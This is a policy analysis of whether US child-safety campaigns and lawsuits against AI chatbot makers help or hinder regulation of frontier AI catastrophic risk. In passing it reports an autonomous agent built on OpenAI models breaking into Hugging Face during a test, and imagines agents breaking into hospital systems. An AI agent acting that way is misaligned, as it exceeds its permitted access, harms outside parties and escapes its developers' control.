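# Child-safety and consumer-harm campaigns about AI, and whether they help or hinder policy on catastrophic risk

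## The two policy agendas and the question that links them

Child-safety policy on artificial intelligence deals with how chatbots affect young users. Catastrophic-risk policy deals with the chance that the most capable AI systems will cause mass casualties or very large damage, through misuse or by acting outside human control. Both have grown quickly in the United States since 2024. They have different founders and mostly different bills, but they put pressure on some of the same companies. OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users and train some of the most capable models in the world.

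The public is behind the child-safety campaigns but is less concerned about catastrophe. *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the tech sector. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also in Transformer, describes a 2025 poll in which existential risk (the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity) came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

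The question is therefore whether concern for children is building the laws, enforcement agencies and alliances that oversight of the most capable systems would need, or is going into age checks and parental controls and leaving less attention for everything else.

### What child-safety advocates want

The campaigns grew out of individual deaths. Juliana Peralta, 13, died by suicide in November 2023 after using Character.AI's chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died in 2024 after an extended relationship with a companion chatbot (one designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant). Adam Raine, 16, died in 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT. KERA News' *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, which carries National Public Radio reporting, describes these deaths and reports at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over harm from chatbots, many of them involving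 children.

Some of the parents who sue also lobby. Cynthia Montoya, Juliana's mother, asked Colorado legislators for a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms, and objected when the state's 2026 chatbot bill did not include one. The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) lists four measures that a national package would have to include to satisfy advocates: age verification on pornography sites, parental consent for app downloads, a duty of care for online platforms, and a private right of action, which lets individuals sue.

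Two Senate bills show how this carries over to chatbots. Under the GUARD Act, as Reason (2026) describes it, every chatbot user would need an account and would have to prove their age to open one. The bill governs access and leaves the conversation alone: Broadband Breakfast's *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* points out that it contains nothing on how a chatbot must respond to a child who expresses suicidal thoughts. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) comes closer to the product itself, with safety by design, parental settings, independent audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children. In the states, ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026. (ITIF is a Washington think tank that mostly opposes them.)

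### What frontier-oversight advocates want

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Lawmakers often define them by the computing power used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Frontier oversight means rules for these companies aimed at catastrophic risk.

Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate in 2026, would have required large developers above the 10^26 line to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, goes further. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident, and defying an emergency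 order would cost up to $20 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Some proposals would let government step in earlier. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block a model and AI firms to have a duty of care, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

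That last clause is an example of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption matters to both camps because the states have done most of the legislating. Under floor preemption, a federal law overrides only state laws weaker than itself. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed floor preemption in November 2026 for the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier developers (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The bill already had a child-protection exemption, which leaves state laws protecting minors in force.

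### Four points of comparison

Child-safety advocates can name victims, and the victims' parents can testify. Advocates of policy on catastrophic risk cannot do the same, because the catastrophe they warn about has not happened. The closest example so far is the breach of July 2026, in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the injured party was a company. The case of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide, falls between the two agendas. His family alleges in a suit against Google that its Gemini chatbot also encouraged him to commit mass violence.

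The two kinds of law also regulate different things. Child-safety laws usually apply to a product and its use. Colorado's version exempts twelve categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines, so the same underlying model could be covered in one app and exempt in another. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the model, regardless of who uses it. Some frontier bills, however, also depend on how a system is used. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have applied to that breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

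The two agendas also differ in timing. The child-safety campaigns began with ex post enforcement, meaning lawsuits and penalties that follow harm. Ex ante regulation imposes duties before or while a product is on sale. For catastrophic risk, the case for acting early is fairly simple, since no company could pay damages on the scale that the rules contemplate. But the difference has narrowed. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Transformer that AI products should pass tests before children use them, as car seats do. His group backed a California bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, whose original version would have required developers to have their products audited for safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a weaker version in 2025.

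Child-safety policy can rely on existing enforcers. Private lawyers bring injury suits, while state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) apply consumer-protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Frontier oversight mostly needs new enforcers, either an office with staff who can judge a safety plan or a department with the authority and willingness to order a shutdown. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 tried to use existing law for both, combining claims about harm to children and "rogue" agents in the same consumer-protection complaints, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

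### Main events, October 2024 to December 2026

- October 2024: Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI.
- July 1, 2025: the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- October 13, 2025: Newsom signed SB 243, a chatbot safety law that other states used as a model.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
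- January 2026: Character.AI settled with the Setzer and Montoya families, among others.
- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.
- October 14, 2026: eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan published her outline for floor preemption, with no bill text by early December.

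### Vehicle, diversion or pretext

On the hopeful view, concern for children helps frontier oversight advance further than it could alone. Weiss, who is part of the child-safety movement, told Transformer that the "kids angle" turned safety into a topic in AI policy when the talk had been about beating China. The tools also overlap. A government that can demand an audit for one kind of harm has inspectors, reporting channels and a legal precedent, and could add tests for help with biological weapons or for loss of human control. The campaigns could also bring political allies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with constituencies that have power of their own.

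The claim about tools is the weak point, because testing whether a chatbot flatters a lonely teenager requires different experts and different secret information from testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. Weiss himself calls age assurance "the linchpin" of most regulation for children, but it does nothing to stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen.

Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI politics, is the main proponent of the opposing view, that the campaigns are a diversion. In *AI & Child Safety*, he argues that a child's death opens a rare period in which legislators will act. Developers then offer age detection and parental controls because they expect narrow fixes to end the pressure. In his account, these fixes work badly because children lie about their age or move to worse services, but they let the company claim that its system worked and that the child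 or the parents got around it. By then the period for action has ended without a law on frontier systems.

Leicht is less pessimistic than this suggests. He thinks the same moment could lay the foundations for federal frontier law if legislators refuse the narrow version, so his argument also supports the view that child-safety campaigns can be a vehicle for broader AI law. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he warns that neighbouring causes would capture a broad popular movement, yet he praises the youth group Encode for pairing its brand with legislation against child sexual abuse material. However, the broader law he has in mind for this moment concerns persuasive machines and human autonomy, and he recommends private governance for "near-term harms rather than long-term risks". Legislators could therefore follow all his advice without reducing catastrophic risk.

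Opponents of regulation have a different complaint, that child safety is a pretext for regulating AI broadly. In its strongest form, the argument is that legislators find it nearly impossible to vote against protecting children, so anyone who wants to restrain AI has every reason to put children in a bill's title. Bills that go well beyond child safety would be evidence for this, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 is the obvious example. ITIF complained in *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) that the draft packed a duty of care for chatbot developers, a ban on AI companions for minors and the repeal of online platforms' liability shield into one AI framework. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* notes that the draft also included reporting requirements for frontier models.

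Nobody seems to have made the full charge in print under their own name. Dean W. Ball comes closest in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, where he writes that some political actors at war with AI in general treat child safety as a "useful entry point". He doesn't name them, and he supports a modest child-safety law himself. EFF, a digital-rights group, makes the narrower accusation that the GUARD Act looks like a child-safety bill but is in practice an age check for users of nearly every public chatbot. That accusation is about privacy, not frontier models.

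"Vehicle" and "pretext" describe much the same mechanism, and people choose between the words largely by whether they like the resulting policy. Evidence that child-safety politics produces frontier rules would therefore support both descriptions. They differ on motive, which can be partly inferred from behaviour. If the pretext theory is right, sponsors should turn down strong protections for children when the broader provisions are missing, and groups whose real concern is AI in general should be drafting the bills. One point against the theory comes from Ball's own essay, which says he knew of no children's advocate who had said anything about coding agents. That would be odd if the advocates were using child safety to get broader AI regulation.

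### What each position predicts

Five observations would help to decide between the positions.

1. **New legal powers.** If the campaigns are a vehicle, investigative powers and legal theories that officials developed for children should turn up in cases against frontier developers over dangers that have nothing to do with minors. If they are a diversion, enforcement should end in age checks and parental controls. A complaint that mentions rogue agents is weak evidence here, and a court order about them would be strong.

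2. **Blocking coalitions.** Parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers together opposed the attempt to put preemption into the defense bill of late 2025, according to MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. The White House has since tried to trade children's safety rules for preemption, a plan that Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes. A vehicle would keep the parents in the coalition after their own laws were safe. On the diversion view they would take the exemption and leave. Their presence in a winning coalition does not show that they won it, either: the Republican objections to the 2025 moratorium that The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists are deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

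3. **Bills that travel together.** HB 286 required a child protection plan from large chatbots alongside the frontier safety plan, so the combination is at least draftable. The vehicle theory predicts that such pairs pass, or that one law's machinery serves the next. Displacement is harder to establish than it looks. It is not enough that a child-safety bill passes while a frontier bill stalls; the frontier bill has to have lost something to it, such as a sponsor or time on the floor.

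4. **Pressure after concessions.** A concession is a safeguard that a company adopts voluntarily or by bargain while regulation threatens. Ball and Leicht agree that OpenAI made some after the lawsuits. Ball regards this as tort law doing its job, and Leicht as a way of deflecting political momentum. If Leicht is right, hearings, bills and suits should thin out afterwards. If demands instead move from the app to the model, the vehicle theory gains.

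5. **Public opinion.** Worry about children should spread to support for frontier rules if the campaigns are a vehicle, and stay with companion apps if they are not. General polls cannot settle this. In an NBC exit poll that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite, more than half of midterm voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, a question that lumps chatbots in with power lines.

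The two agendas may also have little effect on each other. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, told a panel that he would leave children's online safety to the states and give catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under that arrangement, each agenda could succeed or fail independently of the other.

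The Hugging Face breach complicates all five tests. It gave legislators and attorneys general a reason unrelated to child safety to act against frontier developers, so changes before July 2026 are better evidence about the campaigns' effects than later ones.

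## How parents' lawsuits and testimony set the agenda and made legal precedent

The families' campaign began almost two years before the Hugging Face breach. Early on, parents gave legislators specific deaths to respond to, and one parent persuaded a federal judge that a chatbot app can be a product whose maker is liable for its defects. The legal result is more likely to matter for catastrophic risk, because product liability protects adults as well as children.

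### From a child's phone to a Senate hearing

Cynthia Montoya learned what the chatbots had written to her daughter Juliana after police examined the girl's phone. She told National Public Radio (NPR), in a report carried by KERA News, that the bots had raised sexual topics uninvited, that Juliana at first asked them to stop, and that she later confided in a different bot about severe mental health problems. Without logs like these, a family would have little to put in a complaint. The logs record both sides of the conversation, including the point where a child mentions suicide and the chatbot carries on.

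In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025), who is a lawyer, describes her October 2024 lawsuit as the first in the United States to accuse an AI company of wrongful death over a suicide. She told senators that her lawyers had read the last messages her son, Sewell Setzer, wrote to a chatbot, but that she had not. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, claimed the messages as trade secrets.

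Montoya's family sued in September 2025, nearly two years after Juliana died and four months after Garcia's case survived its first serious test in court. *More families sue Character.AI developer* (Gold, 2025) describes how the complaint uses Juliana's chat logs to support claims against the company. In October 2023, she told a bot that she was about to write a suicide note. The family alleges that the defendants didn't point her to help, tell her parents or end the conversation, and that they had cut her off from family and friends "by design, and for market share". Two of the three families who sued that week also alleged that Google misled them, through its parental-control app Family Link, into thinking Character.AI was safe.

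Garcia testified in the same week, on September 16, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. She asked Congress to protect state product-liability and consumer-protection law, and to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols. She also asked it to give parents access to their children's data, ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output to children, stop companies from using the First Amendment as a defence for child exploitation, and keep investigating the industry.

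She put that last phrase in quotation marks, and it matches the wording of a leak from Meta, which she was not suing. Earlier in 2025, Reuters had obtained internal Meta documents that, according to Fortune's (2025) summary, suggested the company's guidelines allowed its chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The leak filled a gap left by the lawsuits, because a company can call a single terrible chat log a malfunction much more easily than it can a written guideline.

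Adam Raine's case also extended the issue beyond Character.AI, a niche entertainment app. His family sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general assistant from a company that also trains frontier models. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for his death.

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act the month after the hearing, and victims' families were present when it cleared committee 22–0 in April 2026, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026). In California, the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) credits the high-profile lawsuits with prompting the state's chatbot bills. The same people appear at each step, so coincidence is unlikely, though neither the sequence of events nor journalists' attributions prove cause.

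Parents had much less influence over what the bills contained. Montoya's story had helped put chatbots on the Colorado legislature's agenda, and a sponsor told her that he would invite her to comment on the draft. She then heard nothing for weeks, and the bill appeared in February 2026 without her input. Healthier Colorado, a nonprofit that helped write the bill, had worked on the text with Google, which Montoya had sued, according to an anonymous source who spoke to NPR. The bill required companies to take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content for minors, and Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represented Montoya, objected that the companies would decide what was feasible. Frontier-oversight advocates who hope to benefit from the parents' access are likely to face the same problem when bills are drafted, probably with more lobbyists involved.

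### The groups behind the parents, and which of them work on frontier oversight

Several kinds of organisation support the families. Tech Justice Law, which litigates and campaigns, represented Garcia, and the Social Media Victims Law Center represented Montoya. Garcia's testimony cites research by ParentsTogether Action, which reported on Character.AI's accounts for children, and Common Sense Media, which assessed the app's risks. One of the most widely repeated numbers in the debate comes from Common Sense Media's July 2025 study, which found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that more than half used them regularly (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critic of the tech industry, worked with Garcia's lawyers and issued a joint statement with them after her win in 2025.

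Encode is the clearest case of overlap with frontier campaigns. Besides its work on child sexual abuse material, the group was a sponsor of SB 1047, the California bill on frontier-model safety that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Common Sense Media's overlap is close but weaker than campaigning for the same bill. It wants pre-release testing of children's products, and frontier advocates want the same sort of testing for models.

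The lawyers have kept to harm that products do to individuals. On October 14, 2026, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits against OpenAI, all for people who say its products harmed them. The state attorneys general who sued the same day added claims about rogue agents. One would expect this difference, because a trial lawyer needs an injured client, and Tech Justice Law won't have one for a claim like that until a frontier system hurts someone in the way advocates fear.

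So the overlap in membership is narrow, but interests overlap somewhat more, mainly because of the first item on Garcia's list. If Congress abolished state liability law for AI companies, it would remove both the families' cases and the main legal remedy for victims of a future catastrophe.

### What the judge decided in May 2025

Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia try to prove nearly all of her claims, without deciding whether a chatbot caused her son's death. Garcia attached the order to her Senate testimony.

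Strict liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm it does even if nobody was careless. Florida applies it only to products, and courts generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway separated the complaint's claims about what the characters wrote from its claims about the app's design, which were that the app did not check ages, had no way for users to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users screen out indecent content. She held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from its design. Among other cases, she cited a Florida trial court's decision to treat Lyft's app as a product after a driver, allegedly distracted by it, hit someone.

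But the conversations were presumably what harmed Sewell. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Much of the ruling's reach depends on this reasoning, which lets a plaintiff hurt by content sue over the design that produced it.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because users have a right to receive what the chatbot produces. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged an age limit on behalf of young male customers. But she declined to hold, "at this stage", that the output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to a language model.

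Negligence requires a duty of care, and a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company had one because it controlled its chatbots, but Conway found no authority for that. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they are in a position to control the risk. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers before they released the app.

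Garcia alleged that Google built the model underlying Character.AI and helped integrate it. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) explains that the judge accepted this as grounds for suing Google as the maker of a component part. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the company, citing alleged internal Google reports on the defects of LaMDA, the earlier model. These claims connect the case more closely to frontier developers than it first appears. Google also rehired both of Character.AI's founders in 2024, and one of them, Shazeer, now co-leads its flagship model, Gemini.

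The judge dismissed one of Garcia's claims, intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct had been directed at her son and she wasn't present. The judge also dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case but left her free to refile against it.

Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* criticizes the ruling's distinction between design and content as illusory, because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what the app does. He also considers an app's design part of the developer's expression, deserving the same protection. He finds the speech holding plainly wrong, since stringing words together is speech, and he faults the judge for ignoring a recent Illinois decision that threw out addiction claims about the game platform Roblox on First Amendment grounds. The free-speech group FIRE's page *Garcia v. Character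 Technologies, Inc* calls Judge Conway's constitutional analysis cursory. On the speech question, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. A rule that a chatbot's words are not speech would be hard to limit, and it would let government censor them for reasons that have nothing to do with children. However, Conway did not adopt that rule and left the question for later.

Conway's holding on product status covers the app. The underlying model entered the case as a component part, through specific allegations about Google's involvement. Garcia's supporters read too much into the order on this point, which matters for frontier oversight. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) presents the core issue as whether the large language model is a defective product.

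### The settlement and the cases that remain

Goldman expected summary judgment, when a judge examines the evidence, and then an appeal to show how much of the ruling could survive, but neither happened. Defendants have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when they lose a motion to dismiss, so no higher court reviewed the order in 2025. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in other states. Nolan reports that the terms are undisclosed and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

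The families had good reason to settle rather than spend years on appeals, but the settlement left a weak precedent. The trial judge's order came at the pleading stage and binds no other court, though lawyers can cite it. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing for other lawyers, use it as an example of a court rejecting the older view that software is not a product. No court decided whether the chatbot's design caused Sewell's death, whether its output is protected speech, or whether Google was responsible for the model it had supplied. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot User's Death Spurs Legal Query* adds that even courts that accept such apps as products have not settled what developers must do to prevent foreseeable harm.

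The ruling's most visible effect was on the number of lawsuits. Goldman predicted that it would encourage plaintiffs' lawyers to file more, and NPR later found a total of at least 75 in state and federal court records. These suits are accusations, but their number matters because defendants who can quietly settle five cases may find it harder to settle dozens.

The most important group of cases is in California, where Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI before filing four more in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix report that the courts have combined many of them as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, a procedure that puts similar cases from different counties before one judge, and that the organisation expects the new four to join. Coordination saves the lawyers from repeating the same disputes over documents, and a single decision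 on whether ChatGPT's design is defective could affect all of the cases. OpenAI has far more money than Character.AI had, so it can afford to defend a case to a verdict and to pay damages if it loses, though it can still settle. If a California court decides these questions, the precedent will concern a frontier developer's general-purpose product, which makes it more relevant to frontier oversight than the Florida order.

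### Whether the precedent would reach a catastrophe

Two scenarios help to test this. In one, a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen, and the people who die never used the model. In the other, an autonomous agent breaks into computer systems that its developer never meant it to touch, on a far larger scale than the Hugging Face breach. The parents' lawsuits are relevant to product status, foreseeability and causation in both scenarios, but to varying degrees.

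Product status would help a plaintiff more when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network than when a model explains how to culture a pathogen. In the pathogen case the harm comes from information, which courts have been least willing to call a product. A plaintiff would have to copy Garcia's approach and attack the design, arguing that the developer did not screen users, did not monitor for dangerous requests, or shipped safeguards that were easy to remove. The missing pathogen screen would correspond to the missing age check in Garcia's case. The agent's break-in looks much more like conduct than expression, so the Lyft analogy fits it better. However, a leading American summary of the law, which Conway cites, defines a product as something distributed commercially. The model in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so a plaintiff harmed in that way would probably have to rely on negligence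 instead.

Foreseeability should be easier to show against a frontier developer than against Character.AI. Garcia needed allegations about what Google's employees had written internally, whereas frontier developers publish assessments of whether their models could help attackers, which a victim's lawyer could cite. The risk is that a company's lawyers will advise it to write less down. A law requiring safety plans and incident reports, as Utah's HB 286 would have, would prevent this, which is one reason to see frontier rules and private lawsuits as complements. The other half of Florida's test is control over the risk, which is easy to show when a company runs the model on its own servers. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone can download to run a copy, gives up that control on release, and a plaintiff would need to persuade a court that the decision to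 publish was itself negligent.

Causation is the weakest part of the pathogen case, because a criminal stands between the developer and the dead. In the families' cases the user and the victim were the same person, and a log connected them to the product. Courts have mostly refused to hold media producers liable for violence by their customers. Conway cited one decision about games, films and internet material that had allegedly driven a consumer to kill, and another about a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. Both plaintiffs lost on the ground that ideas are not products. Aiding-and-abetting claims also look weak. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that Twitter was not liable for Islamic State's use of a service that was open to everyone. Conway allowed the claim against Google only because its services were not open to the public and had been tailored to Character Technologies'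 needs, whereas a chatbot that anyone can sign up for is closer to Twitter.

Two points favour victims of AI misuse. Florida already extends strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, so the dead need not have been customers. A misuse case could also reach court before any catastrophe. JURIST notes that, according to the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, a 15-year-old who shot and killed two people at a Wisconsin school in December 2024 had used Character.AI's chatbots. That use is not evidence that the chatbots contributed to the killings. But a suit by victims of a similar attack, with better evidence of a link, could show how courts treat a third party's violence.

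The claim against Google as a component maker is probably the part of the Garcia ruling that would help most, because most people who use a frontier model use it through another company's product. Goldman worries that the reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for whatever others build on its model, which he thinks would push developers to stop letting third parties use their models at all. Liability that extends from the app to the model is desirable for reducing catastrophic risk, although his objection about the cost to smaller companies is fair. The allegations against Google were also narrower than his reading of them. Garcia alleged that Google had invented the model and taken a substantial part in building it into the app, which goes well beyond selling access.

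### When the company cannot pay

Even under a perfect liability rule, plaintiffs can collect only what the defendant has. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that draws on Reuters, states that five private settlements from January were neither final nor paid at that point. The lawsuits were only one cause of the collapse, since the company was also losing $8 to $9 million a month on computing and staff. The families' best protection is that the bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against Google. Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, reports that in early December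 the company was seeking approval for two sales worth $44.7 million in total. The assets on offer included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, about a tenth of them registered to minors.

Character.AI could not promptly pay for harm to a handful of families. Even a much richer defendant would fall far short of paying for a catastrophe. Suppose an accident does $1 trillion of damage and the responsible firm can pay $50 billion before going bankrupt. Liability then covers 5% of the harm, and the victims or the government bear the other $950 billion.

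The shortfall also weakens the firm's incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose a testing programme would cut the chance of the accident by one in a thousand. The expected benefit to society is a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, but the firm's expected saving is a thousandth of $50 billion, or $50 million. If the programme costs $200 million, society should want it, but a firm that cares only about its legal exposure will skip it. Because the firm can lose no more than $50 billion, its liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion accident than a $100 billion one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The firm's expected saving is even smaller if the victims are not certain to win. If problems of causation give them only an even chance, it falls to $25 million, or 2.5% of the benefit to society.

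Opponents of strict liability for AI usually worry that it would deter too much. John O. McGinnis, a Northwestern law professor whom JURIST quotes, argues that courts cannot know enough to weigh all the consequences, and that liability without fault would discourage systems that do more good than harm. That may be right for ordinary accidents, where the firm pays in full and the product's benefits go mostly to other people. The argument has little force for a trillion-dollar harm, because the firm would pay only a small fraction of the cost.

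One response is to require developers to carry insurance. If the law required $200 billion of cover on top of the firm's own $50 billion, the money available would rise to $250 billion, or a quarter of the harm. The premium would matter as much as the payout, because an insurer that charged less to firms with better safeguards would in effect be regulating them before anything went wrong. If the yearly chance of the accident were one in a thousand, a fair premium for that cover would be about $200 million a year. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none here. Private insurers also probably would not take on $200 billion of exposure to a single event, so the government would probably have to back part of it and would then need its own inspectors.

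The other reply is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation as punishment. They could work only in near misses, because after a catastrophe the firm would have nothing left to pay them. Suppose the fault that would one day cause a trillion-dollar accident first causes a hundred smaller incidents, each doing $100 million of damage. If the firm has $50 billion, spreading the uncovered $950 billion over those incidents would add $9.5 billion to each award. The firm could pay the first award and would then have a strong reason to fix the fault. But the award would not stand under current law. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensation will satisfy due process. At nine times compensation, the limit would be $900 million, less than a tenth of the $9.5 billion needed. Someone also has to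 bring the case. The Hugging Face breach is the closest example so far of such an incident, and a company like Hugging Face, which depends on good relations with AI developers, has less reason to sue one of them than a parent has.

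## Child safety in the Senate's 99–1 vote against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

Lawsuits would recover only a fraction of a catastrophe's cost, so rules that apply in advance matter more. In 2025 most of the American legislators writing such rules for AI worked in state capitals, and that summer Congress came close to banning such state rules for years. The Senate rejected the ban 99–1, partly out of concern for children, and so protected oversight of frontier AI by accident. But only one of the Republicans whose votes mattered clearly acted on child safety, and she had a second reason. Child-safety concerns that summer were also mostly about social media, with chatbots a small part.

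### From a ten-year ban to a five-year pause

The moratorium began in May 2025, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee released text that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (reproduced in Tech Policy Press, 2025). Republicans put it in President Trump's tax and spending bill. *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes state governments as outraged. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22. By then its drafters had limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

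The bill was moving through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, senators can remove provisions that have little to do with the budget, such as a ban on state regulation. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of broadband funding. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he first proposed denying states that regulated AI access to a $42 billion broadband fund, and later narrowed the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian ruled on June 27 that a narrower version could stay in the bill, according to News From The States.

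Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican critic. On June 29, she announced a compromise with Cruz, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full as amendment No. 2602. The compromise cut the ban from ten years to five and applied it only to states that took some of the $500 million. It also named several kinds of state law that could survive, including laws on child online safety and child sexual abuse material. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, Blackburn said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

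### The wording that sank the compromise

To be exempt, a state law had to be "generally applicable" and deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The amendment gave child online safety as one example of a subject that a generally applicable law might cover.

That same night, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock 2025), which concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Their main example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists against imitation by AI. Almost all of the act's burden falls on AI companies, so a court could easily call that burden disproportionate. The drafters might have meant the condition about burden to apply only to the last item in their list, judge-made common law, but the comma before the condition suggests that it applies to the whole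 list. Arnold and Bullock also expected companies to be able to sue states directly under the moratorium, so even a weak argument about burden could tie up a child-safety law in court.

*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, disagrees. It argues that the moratorium already spared generally applicable law, including consumer protection and common-law remedies, and that the compromise only added some examples. That is a fair answer for older laws. A state could probably still have used its ban on deceptive business practices against a chatbot company, and Megan Garcia's lawsuit, which rests largely on ordinary tort law, would have had a decent chance of surviving.

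The exemption offers little protection to chatbot laws. A statute that tells companion chatbots how to respond to a suicidal child applies only to AI, so it would probably fail the "generally applicable" condition, whatever burden it imposed. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, made a similar point before the vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists chatbot proposals in New York, Minnesota and North Carolina that she said could not take effect. She also said that states would have to prove their laws imposed no undue burden. The amendment does not say who must prove this, though a court might well have required it of the state claiming the exemption.

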